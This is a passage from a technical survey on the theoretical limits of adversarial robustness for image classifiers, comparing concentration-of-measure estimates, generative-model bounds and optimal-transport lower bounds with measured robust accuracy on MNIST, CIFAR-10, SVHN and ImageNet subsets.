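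Gaussian data are the easiest case for this method because half-spaces are provably the best sets there. The check on Gaussian data is therefore good evidence that the optimisation and finite-sample errors are small, but it cannot reveal a modelling error on images. The lower bound α limits that error, and the half-space estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are close to this bound.

### Sample sizes and held-out images

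The formal guarantees require far more data than any of these datasets contain. Prescott and colleagues prove that the estimate for half-spaces is accurate to within δ, in both α and the probability of the expansion, if the sample size is at least a constant times n log n/δ². CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and its n is 3,072. For an error of one percentage point, the guarantee would require about 250 million images if the constant were 1, and about 23 billion with the constants in their proof.

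The convergence theorem for boxes is even further from practical use. It assumes a sample of T⁴ images, where T is the number of boxes. With the penalty that Mahloujifar and colleagues derive, the bound on the chance of failure for MNIST-sized images drops below 1 only when T reaches about 140 million, which requires about 4 × 10³² images. Their experiments used 5 to 75 boxes. The theorem shows that the approach is sound in principle, but it gives no error margin for an estimate from a real dataset.

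Fresh images provide that margin. Once the search has chosen a region, its risk and adversarial risk are proportions that can be measured on images not used in the search, so the complexity of the family no longer matters. Prescott and colleagues split each dataset in half to do this and repeated the procedure five times with different splits. With 30,000 test images, a proportion of 5% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. The resulting upper bound on h is reliable as long as the test images are independent draws from the distribution of interest.

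The 2019 study departed from this rule in one respect. Mahloujifar and colleagues ran each search on training images but chose the number of boxes or balls that gave the lowest adversarial risk on the test images. The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If they had compared ten equally good settings, each with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, the lowest result would on average have been about 0.6 points too low. A third set of images would have removed this bias, but it is small, especially compared with the optimisation error of more than 60 points in the Gaussian check, which made the estimate too high.

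Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object instead that researchers have made these estimates only for low-resolution images and have not followed how concentration changes as the resolution of the same pictures rises. Repeating the half-space search on colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels would require a covariance matrix with 23 billion entries. But if the small images are block averages of large ones, part of the answer needs no new search, because the averaging argument of Shafahi and colleagues shows that any upper bound on h for the small images also holds for the large ones. The budget stays the same in ℓ∞ and is b times as large in ℓ2 for blocks of b × b pixels.

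## Measured concentration of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image sets

Three studies have searched image datasets for error regions that grow as little as possible. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) searched MNIST. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) and Prescott and colleagues (2021) searched MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and SVHN (32 × 32 colour photographs of house numbers). Each result gives a region's risk and adversarial risk as percentages measured on held-out images. The adversarial risk is an upper bound on h.

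### Results for the ℓ2 norm

Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space that contains 1% of the MNIST digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. When Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the same method, their half-space contained 1.18% of the test digits, and 23.40% of the digits were in it or within 4.74 of it. A classifier with this error region would therefore misclassify almost a quarter of the digits under perturbations of up to 4.74, well below the average distance of 6.59.

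Mahloujifar and colleagues then searched for regions made of balls, using 20 balls for MNIST, five for CIFAR-10 and ten for each of the other sets. Each arrow in the table points from a region's risk to its adversarial risk.

| Dataset | α | ℓ2 budget | Half-space | Union of balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% |
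| MNIST | 0.01 | 4.74 | 1.18% → 23.40% | 1.07% → 10.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.2453 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.4905 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.9810 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 1.58 | not reported | 5.07% → 7.77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 3.16 | not reported | 4.99% → 16.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 4.74 | not reported | 5.21% → 20.10% |
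| SVHN | 0.05 | 0.3127 | not reported | 6.92% → 7.34% |
| SVHN | 0.05 | 0.6254 | not reported | 7.30% → 8.16% |
| SVHN | 0.05 | 0.9381 | not reported | 7.56% → 8.94% |

On CIFAR-10, neither kind of region grows by more than 1.5 percentage points, and the half-space gains slightly less than the balls at all three budgets. If the 3,072 colour values were instead independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.25, every region holding 5% of the images would grow to hold at least 98.9% of them at a budget of 0.981. Correlation between pixels in photographs probably explains the difference.

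The figures for the greyscale sets are less conclusive. They do rule out concentration close to that of noise. For independent Gaussian pixels with a standard deviation of 0.3, a budget of 1.58 would expand every region of 1% to at least 99.8%, while the balls on MNIST reach only 2.19% with the same budget. But at a budget of 4.74, h could lie anywhere between 1% and 10% on MNIST, and between 5% and 20% on Fashion-MNIST. A better search might lower the upper ends of these ranges. The search by Prescott and colleagues can be run for the ℓ2 norm, but they published results only for ℓ∞.

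On SVHN, the regions hold 5.00% of the training images but around 7% of the test images. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the same kind of region holds nearly equal shares of training and test images on CIFAR-10. SVHN's standard training and test sets may differ slightly. When Prescott and colleagues pooled the images and split them at random, their region held 5.23% of the test half. In any case, the growth on SVHN is small, between 0.4 and 1.4 percentage points.

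### Results for the ℓ∞ norm

For ℓ∞ perturbations, Mahloujifar and colleagues used the space outside a set of boxes as the error region, and Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces. The table's last column gives the range for the intrinsic robustness limit. The half-space gives the lower end, and the upper end is 1 − α, which no distribution can exceed.

| Dataset | α | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes (2019) | Half-space (2021) | Range for the limit |
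|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% | 98.65% to 99% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.11% → 5.89% | 1.24% → 1.52% | 98.48% to 99% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 98.25% to 99% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.21% → 9.92% | 1.27% → 1.98% | 98.02% to 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% | 94.72% to 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 4/255 | 6.05% → 13.66% | 5.22% → 5.68% | 94.32% to 95% |
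| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 93.72% to 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% | 92.66% to 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5.92% → 11.56% | 5.33% → 6.04% | 93.96% to 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.2 | 6.00% → 14.82% | 5.34% → 6.82% | 93.18% to 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6.13% → 18.87% | 5.24% → 8.01% | 91.99% to 95% |
| SVHN | 0.05 | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% | 94.44% to 95% |

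Prescott and colleagues report 17.46% for the boxes on Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, but that is the training figure from the 2019 paper, and the test figure is 18.87%. The difference does not affect the comparison, since the half-space has a far lower adversarial risk in every row. The half-space results also varied little over five random splits of each dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.21 points.

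The boxes did worse mostly because of the search, which failed in the same way on Gaussian data, and partly because they overfitted the training images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the region outside 40 boxes grew to 13.69% on the training images and 18.13% on the test images. At 16/255, with 75 boxes, the figures were 19.77% and 28.83%. Overfitting cannot be the main cause because even the training figures are more than twice those of the half-spaces.

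The 2019 results already contained a sign of this. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 4/255 moves the image by at most 0.87 in ℓ2 distance. The union of balls that grew to 6.56% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.981 can therefore grow to at most 6.56% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The search with boxes, which targeted that ℓ∞ budget, found a set that grew to 13.66%.

A hypothetical region based on one pixel illustrates how growth on MNIST can be as small as half a percentage point. Most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white. Suppose 1.25% of the digits have a brightness of at least 0.7 at one particular pixel near the edge of the frame, and a classifier gets exactly these digits wrong. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push a digit into this region only if its brightness at that pixel is already at least 0.4. If few digits have a brightness between 0.4 and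 0.7 there, the region grows little.

Error regions of this kind also limit what the ℓ∞ figures can show about photographs. For the Gaussian noise described above, the best region holding 5% of the images would grow to 6.4% at 8/255, close to the 6.28% measured on CIFAR-10. So the small growth at 8/255 comes mostly from the norm, and data that are strongly concentrated under ℓ2 would show it too. The ℓ2 results are better evidence that photographs differ from the distributions in the theorems.

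Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues went further and concluded that it is not an important factor on these benchmarks. The stronger conclusion is justified for the ℓ∞ norm, because h exceeds α by at most about three points in every row of the table. It is also reasonable for ℓ2 perturbations of CIFAR-10. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under the larger ℓ2 budgets, only the weaker conclusion has support.

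### Early comparisons with trained classifiers

A region with a risk of 5% is a poor benchmark for a classifier with an error rate of 13%, because h rises with α. The best-known robust classifiers in 2019 were the adversarially trained networks that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Their CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 12.70% on unperturbed images and 52.96% under attack at 8/255. Comparing the 52.96% attacked error rate with the 18.13% reached by the boxes would have exaggerated the gap, so Mahloujifar and colleagues also searched for regions with about the same risk as each classifier.

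| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Classifier's error, clean → attacked | Region's risk → adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 12.70% → 52.96% | 14.22% → 29.21% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Madry and colleagues | 1.20% → 10.70% | 1.35% → 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | Schott and colleagues | 1.00% → 20.00% | 1.08% → 2.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the network's error by 40 percentage points, while the region grew by 15. The network was therefore far from the limit, even as estimated by a weak search. Prescott and colleagues did not repeat the measurement at this risk, so nobody knows how far below 29.21% the figure for a half-space would be.

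On MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm, the gap was only 2.4 points, so the network of Madry and colleagues was about as robust as the best region the search had found. Mahloujifar and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was close to the intrinsic limit, and they described the region's adversarial risk as an estimated lower bound for existing classifiers. But that risk is an upper bound on h, so a classifier may do better.

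The near-match disappeared with the half-space of Prescott and colleagues. This region holds 1.25% of the digits, slightly more than the network's error rate of 1.20%, and grows to only 1.75%. The gap between the network and the best known region widened from 2.4 points to 9, although neither the network nor the digits had changed, so the earlier gap reflected a limit of the box search rather than of MNIST.

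Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar near-match in average distances. Madry and colleagues' robust MNIST network had an error rate of 1.4% and an average ℓ2 distance to the nearest error of 5.0, compared with 6.59 for the half-space. Gilmer and colleagues warned that the network's true average distance was probably lower than 5.0, because attacks do not always find the nearest error.

This second near-match also looks weaker when compared with the union of balls, because only 10.09% of the digits lie within 4.74 of that union. Gilmer and colleagues found that, on the spheres, different inputs were almost equally far from their nearest errors. If the same held on MNIST, about half of the digits would lie within 5.0 of one of the robust network's errors. By this rough estimate, far fewer digits lie within about 5 of the balls than of the network's errors, even though the two average distances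 differ little.

### The gap on CIFAR-10 now

Researchers now compare robust classifiers mainly on a public leaderboard. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.04%, three points below the figure Mahloujifar and colleagues used. By late 2020, the leading network had reached 65.87%.

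*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the leaderboard's 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The most robust one correctly classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images and 75.28% under attack. The table gives error rates instead, for comparison with the half-space of Prescott and colleagues.

| Classifier or region on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean error or risk | Error under attack or adversarial risk |
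|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 5.22% | 100% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 12.86% | 55.96% |
| Leading network, late 2020 | 8.90% | 34.13% |
| Most robust network in Bunzel's list | 6.4% | 24.72% |
| Half-space | 5.22% | 6.28% |

The ordinary network and the half-space happen to have the same risk, 5.22%. Expanding the network's error region by 8/255 covers every test image, while expanding the half-space by the same amount covers about 1% of them. Concentration cannot explain this difference, since it puts the same lower bound on both. The difference comes from the shape and position of the error region, as in the example of the ten separate pieces on a line.

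The most robust network falls 18 percentage points short of the 93.7% that the half-space permits. The network's risk is 6.4% and the half-space's is 5.22%, but this difference matters little. The half-spaces for CIFAR-10 gained about 1 point at 8/255 and 2 points at 16/255, so a half-space starting from 6.4% would probably reach about 7.5%. Concentration can therefore account for roughly 1 of the 18 points that attacks add to the network's error rate.

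The true gap may be larger than 18 points, because an image that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. The network comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes a way to make a trained network more robust by simplifying its internal features. The paper reports that the network's robust accuracy is 78.21% under a different attack, projected gradient descent with 50 steps. AutoAttack found errors near a further 3% of the test images.

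Bunzel's list for this setting covers networks published from 2018 to 2024, so a network from 2025 or 2026 could also have narrowed the gap. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between 2018 and late 2020, and by about 9 points between then and 2024. Networks are still far below the concentration limit, so the slower rise doesn't suggest that they are reaching it.

The gap under the ℓ2 norm was smaller but still clear in 2020. At a budget of 0.5, the leading network on RobustBench had an error rate of 5.26% on unperturbed images and 19.47% under attack. The union of balls had almost the same initial risk, 5.14%, which grew to 5.83% at a budget of 0.4905. The attack therefore added about 14 percentage points to the network's error, and concentration could account for less than one of them. Networks have probably improved since then.

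### What a limit of 93.7% allows

The CIFAR-10 result supports only the claim that concentration does not rule out a classifier with a risk of about 5% and a robustness of about 94% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The intrinsic limit on robustness is no lower for more accurate classifiers, because h cannot rise when α falls. According to Bunzel, ordinary networks have reached 99.5% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. The limit at their error rate is also at least 93.7%.

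Building such a classifier from the half-space requires the correct label of every possible image, so the result does not show that training could find one. Prescott and colleagues leave open whether it could.

The result also doesn't show that the true classes are far apart. The limit is calculated using the perturbed image's own correct label, whereas a benchmark uses the original image's label. Suppose that 10% of CIFAR-10 images lay within 8/255 of an image whose true class was different. The half-space would still grow to just 6.28%, and the limit would still be at least 93.7%. But a classifier with this error region could also fail the benchmark on those 10%, which would lower its robust accuracy to as little as 83.7%. The 93.7% therefore bounds only the effect of concentration, and the highest possible benchmark score could be lower.

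Dohmatob's theorem requires the images of each class to be concentrated, but the published percentages are for all classes together. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so at least one class has 5.22% or more of its images in the half-space. No class can have more than 62.8% of its images in the expansion, since that would exceed the total. At least one class is therefore not concentrated in the way the theorem requires at this budget.

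The other nine classes could be concentrated in principle. The half-space might contain 52% of the images in one class and none from the others, in which case it would provide no evidence about the others. That seems unlikely because a flat cut through pixel values defines the half-space, and images of many classes can be bright or dark in the same places. If the half-space contained an equal share of every class, that share would grow from about 5.2% to 6.3%, and no class would be concentrated. Neither Mahloujifar and colleagues nor Prescott and colleagues break down their regions by class, although the datasets include the labels needed to do so.

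All these measurements used images of at most 32 × 32 pixels, and there appears to be no sample-based estimate of h for photographs of the size used in ImageNet. The 2026 study of image resolution by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used larger photographs, but it estimated class volumes, not h. An estimate of h for ImageNet could be compared with many robust classifiers. The 30 networks in Bunzel's list have an average accuracy of 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The ten most robust have an average clean accuracy of 77.94%, so a comparison at matched risk would need an α of about 0.22, more than four times the value used for CIFAR-10.

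## Limits from generative models and optimal transport

A search for slow-growing error regions can only give a lower bound on the robustness limit. Proving an upper bound requires showing that every error region grows, which takes a formula for the distribution. No one has such a formula for photographs. A generative model, however, makes images from random numbers with a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, so results about Gaussian distributions can be extended to the images it produces. Another approach uses real images and looks for pairs with different labels that are too close together for any classifier to get both right under attack.

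### Images as a smooth function of Gaussian variables

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator g. It takes a latent vector z, which is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and returns the image g(z). A function ω, called the modulus of continuity, describes how smooth the generator is:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂) for all z and z′.

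A latent step of length t therefore changes the image by at most ω(t). If ω(t) = Lt, the generator is Lipschitz with constant L, so it stretches distances by at most a factor of L.

The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so an adversarial example is any nearby image that receives a different label from the original. Let ε be the budget and t the latent step for which ω(t) = ε. The proof works in the latent space:

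1. For each label i, collect the latent vectors whose images the classifier gives some other label. Write their probability as Φ(aᵢ).
2. Expand this set by t. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, its probability rises to at least Φ(aᵢ + t).
3. The vectors gained in this way produce images with label i, but each is within t of a vector whose image has another label. The two images differ by at most ε.
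4. Add up the gains over all labels.

The share of images with an adversarial example within ε is therefore at least

Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ)].

For a Lipschitz generator, t = ε/L. The table gives the guaranteed share for L = 10 and equally common labels.

| Budget ε | Latent step t | Two labels | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.0% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 38.3% | 62.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 68.3% | 88.7% |
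| 20 | 2 | 95.4% | 99.5% |

Whether these budgets are small depends on the norm of the images. An MNIST digit has an ℓ2 norm of about 9, so a budget of 10 is enough to erase it. Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that their typical norm equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. A budget of 2L is then small if L is much smaller than √d. With d = 100 and L = 1, the budget is 20% of the typical norm.

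The bound is exact if the generator stretches all distances equally and a flat boundary in the latent space separates two labels. Other boundaries can leave classifiers much less robust. Suppose the label depends on whether the sum of the rounded-down latent coordinates is even or odd, which divides the space like a checkerboard. With 100 latent variables, a step of 0.03 is enough to change the label of at least 95% of images, compared with 2.4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

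The theorem also covers perfect classifiers, for the same reason as the theorem for the cube. If a continuous generator produces images of both cats and dogs, it also produces the images on a path between them, and many of its images must lie near a true border. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the result applies to human vision too, so if small perturbations cannot fool people, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with many latent variables.

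The images produced by a Lipschitz generator with 100 latent variables have zero volume in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. Like the concentric spheres, they are an exception to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' claim that localisation undermines every such theorem.

### Estimates for SVHN and CIFAR-10

Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent variables on each of SVHN and CIFAR-10. For each generator, they computed a distance within which at least 25% of images must have an adversarial example, whatever the classifier. They compared this distance with the one within which their attack changed trained networks' labels for 25% of images. The table expresses both distances as percentages of the typical norm.

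| Allowed change | SVHN: limit | SVHN: ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10: limit | CIFAR-10: adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 1.6% | 0.66% | 1.6% | 0.36% |
| Image, to another generated image | 36% | 3.1% | 10% | 0.83% |
| Image, to any image | 36% | 1.4% | 10% | 0.20% |

For ten equally common labels, the formula's guaranteed share reaches 25% at t = 0.158. Dividing this t by the typical latent norm of about 10 gives the latent limit of 1.6%. The networks come within factors of 2.4 and 4.4 of this limit. For arbitrary changes to the image, the factors are 26 and 50.

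Part of the difference arises because the networks are easier to fool with images that the generator cannot produce. Fawzi and colleagues show that replacing each input with the nearest generated image before classifying it limits this weakness. If a perturbation moves a generated image by a distance ρ, the generated image nearest to the result is at most ρ away from it, and therefore at most 2ρ from the original. The modified classifier is therefore at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as the original classifier is to changes that lead to other generated images.

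The rest of the difference comes from the use of ω, the largest image change that a latent step of a given length can cause. The step that crosses the nearest boundary may change the image much less, so the limit on image changes is too high. Error in estimating ω has the opposite effect. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the largest change by gradient descent from 100 latent vectors, and if a search misses the steepest direction, the resulting limit is too low.

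Even if the CIFAR-10 figure is right, it does not make adversarial examples inevitable at the usual budgets. If colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, a typical image has an ℓ2 norm of 27.7. Ten percent of that is 2.8, more than five times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

To extend the result to real photographs, let δ be the smallest average distance the generated images would have to be moved to match the distribution of the real ones. For ten equally common labels and a concave ω, the average distance from a real image to a change of label is at most ω(0.47) + δ. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure δ for their generators, so the percentages in the table apply only to generated images. The same caution applies to other work that studies natural images through a generator, such as *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019).

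### One generator for each class

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, removed the need for a path between classes by giving each class its own generator. They also used the error-region definition, so their limits concern the same quantity as the set searches. Suppose class i makes up a share pᵢ of the images, the classifier errs on a share αᵢ of it, and its generator has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. Then

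adversarial risk ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ.

Here δ is the probability that a random latent vector lies where the generator stretches some nearby distance by a factor of more than Lᵢ. Lᵢ has the same role as the noise level σ in Dohmatob's theorem. Ignoring δ, if a classifier errs on 5% of each class and ε/L is 1, its robustness is at most 74%.

For MNIST, the estimated constants for the first five digits ranged from 7.8 to 10.3. An ordinary generator for all ten digits had a constant of 27, because it also has to cover the differences between digits. Zhang and colleagues say that, with this constant, the limit from Fawzi and colleagues' theorem is vacuous at budgets below 3. This is true of a simplified version of the theorem, but the full sum still guarantees that about 18% of images have an adversarial example within a budget of 3.

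The comparison with trained classifiers used digits from a conditional generator and ImageNet10, a set of generated photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, from ten ImageNet classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues trained robust classifiers on the generated images and attacked the classifiers on new ones.

| Images | α | ℓ2 budget | Upper limit on robustness | Best trained classifier |
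|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | 1.5% | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Generated MNIST | 1.5% | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Generated MNIST | 1.5% | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 15% | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 15% | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 15% | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

On ImageNet10, the best classifier correctly classified 83.4% of unperturbed images, and attacks with a budget of 3 lowered its accuracy by about 56 percentage points. Under the theorem, only about five of those points are inevitable, the difference between 85% and 80%.

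These limits assume that the classifier misclassifies at least a fraction α of every class. A classifier that concentrates its errors in as few classes as possible can do better, because expansion adds less when one class holds most of the errors. With the constants that the published limits imply, the limit for such a classifier at a budget of 3 would rise to about 97.9% for the digits and 84.3% for ImageNet10.

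The limits are also probably too low because Zhang and colleagues' method tends to underestimate the constants. Around each of 1,000 latent vectors, they tried 2,000 random neighbours and kept the largest stretch, then took the 99.9th percentile of the 1,000 results. Random steps in 100 dimensions seldom point in the steepest direction. If a generator stretched only one of its 100 latent directions, the estimate would be a little under half of the true constant. Doubling every constant would change the limit at a budget of 2 to the table's limit at a budget of 1, which would widen the gap between the limits and the trained classifiers.

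Zhang and colleagues also attacked the classifiers using only images that the generator can produce. The classifiers were much more robust to these attacks, and on ImageNet10 their robustness came closer to the theoretical limit. In principle, this robustness is a lower bound on the limit, because one can correct all of a classifier's errors outside the generated images without changing its risk. But the attack needs a suitable latent vector, which is hard to find, and any error it misses makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

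All these estimates use generative adversarial networks from 2019 or earlier, which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The same theorems would apply to a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, if its sampling added no further randomness. Its latent vector would have as many coordinates as the image, and the limit would again depend on how much the model stretches distances.

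### Whether the two kinds of figure conflict

Generative models give upper bounds on the maximum achievable robustness, and set search gives lower bounds on it. The two would conflict only if an upper bound fell below a lower bound for the same distribution, norm, perturbation budget and error rate.

The two studies' results on digits can be roughly compared, assuming that both scale pixel values from 0 to 1. At an ℓ2 budget of 3.16, Mahloujifar and colleagues' union of balls on MNIST gives a limit of at least 95.9%. At a budget of 3, the generator gives a limit of at most 97.2%, or about 97.9% if the errors can be concentrated in one class. The thresholds differ slightly, at 1% and 1.5%, and the generated digits are not MNIST itself, but the figures are compatible.

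Most of the difference between the 80.0% for ImageNet10 and the lower bounds of about 93% for CIFAR-10 comes from the error rates, which are 15% for ImageNet10 and 5% for CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues use the prediction-change definition, so their figures are not comparable with either.

### Two images within twice the budget

The limits so far depend on a classifier's error rate or on a generator, but the one in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) depends on neither. Suppose two images have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either image into it. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two images. This argument uses the corrupted-instance definition, as benchmarks do.

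Six equally likely points on a line show how to count the unavoidable errors. Class A has points at 2, 5 and 9, and class B has points at 0.5, 1 and 3.5. The budget is 1, so two points from different classes conflict if they are at most 2 apart. The point at 2 conflicts with all three class B points, and the point at 5 conflicts with the one at 3.5. The point at 9 has no conflicts.

Five of the six points are involved in a conflict, but a classifier need not fail on all five. Its minimum number of errors is at least the size of a maximum matching, which is the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no point. Here a maximum matching has two pairs, for example 2 with 0.5 and 5 with 3.5. A classifier must fail on at least one point in each pair, so it makes at least two errors. A classifier that labels points below 3 as B and points above 3 as A makes exactly two, at 2 and 3.5, and is right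 everywhere within distance 1 of the other four points. The lowest possible error under attack is therefore 2/6, or 33%.

For two classes, a theorem of König and Egerváry shows that the smallest number of points that must be removed to eliminate every conflict equals the size of the maximum matching. Once those points are removed, attacked versions of the remaining points from different classes can't coincide, so a classifier can label them all correctly.

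Optimal transport extends this from points to distributions. Pair up the probability of the two classes so that as little of it as possible joins inputs more than 2ε apart, and let C be the share that still does. For equally common classes,

lowest error under attack = (1 − C)/2.

In the example, the best pairing joins 2 with 0.5, 5 with 3.5 and 9 with 1. Only the last pair is more than 2 apart, so C is 1/3 and the lowest error is again 1/3. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives further formulae of this kind, including bounds that depend on the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

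Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching to the classes numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the minimum error on the two greyscale sets was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and the best any classifier can do is guess. On CIFAR-10, errors became unavoidable only above a budget of 0.2, whereas defences had worked only up to 0.1.

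In the ℓ2 norm, adversarially trained networks had higher error than the minimum possible, and the gap grew with the perturbation budget. Training stopped converging at budgets of about 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet reducing every classifier to guessing took a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. By this measure, CIFAR-10 had the best separated classes of the three, although it was the hardest to classify robustly.

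### More than two classes

With three classes, the best achievable accuracy under attack no longer depends only on which pairs of points an attacker can confuse. For example, three equally likely points, one from each class, might lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the sides are between 1.73ε and 2ε long, an attacker can confuse any two of the points, but no single input is within ε of all three. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. If the sides are shorter than 1.73ε, one input is within ε of all three points, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time.

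Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, handle such cases with a conflict hypergraph. It records every group of differently labelled images that the attacker can turn into one common input. Let q_v be the probability that a classifier, which may choose labels at random, is right on image v under attack. Within each group the values of q_v can add up to at most 1. Maximising the average of q_v under these constraints gives the highest possible robust accuracy on the dataset. (For the triangle, the paper prints these accuracies as losses.)

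Dai and colleagues solved this exactly for three classes with 1,000 images each, under the ℓ2 norm. On aeroplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, adversarial training could not get the error much below 60% at a perturbation budget where the optimal error was close to zero. This gap was much larger than earlier work had found for two classes. The network made these errors on its own training data, so a lack of training images cannot be the whole explanation.

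The full calculation for all ten classes required too much computation, so Dai and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on the optimum. Larger groups of images had little effect. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, the hypergraph contained three million groups of three images and ten million groups of four, but these did not change the computed lower bound on the error. They also compared the optimum with the best certified classifiers, which come with a proof of robustness at individual inputs.

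| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Error of the best certified classifier | Lower bound on the optimal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

### Distances between differently labelled images

The zeros in the last column mean that the calculation found no conflicts that force an error. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) directly measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest such distance in each dataset.

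| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from selected ImageNet classes. The MNIST distance also exceeds 2ε at the more usual budget of 0.3, where 2ε is 0.6. On CIFAR-10, no two training images conflict until the budget reaches 0.106, or 27/255.

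Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes, not just samples, are at least 2r apart, then giving each input the label of the nearest class achieves perfect robust accuracy against changes smaller than r. Pal and colleagues' second theorem relies on separation in the same way.

A large ℓ∞ distance is weak evidence that two classes are far apart, because a large difference in one coordinate is enough to produce it. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the 3,072 colour values in two copies of the same photograph would typically put the copies about 0.26 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, which is further than the closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10.

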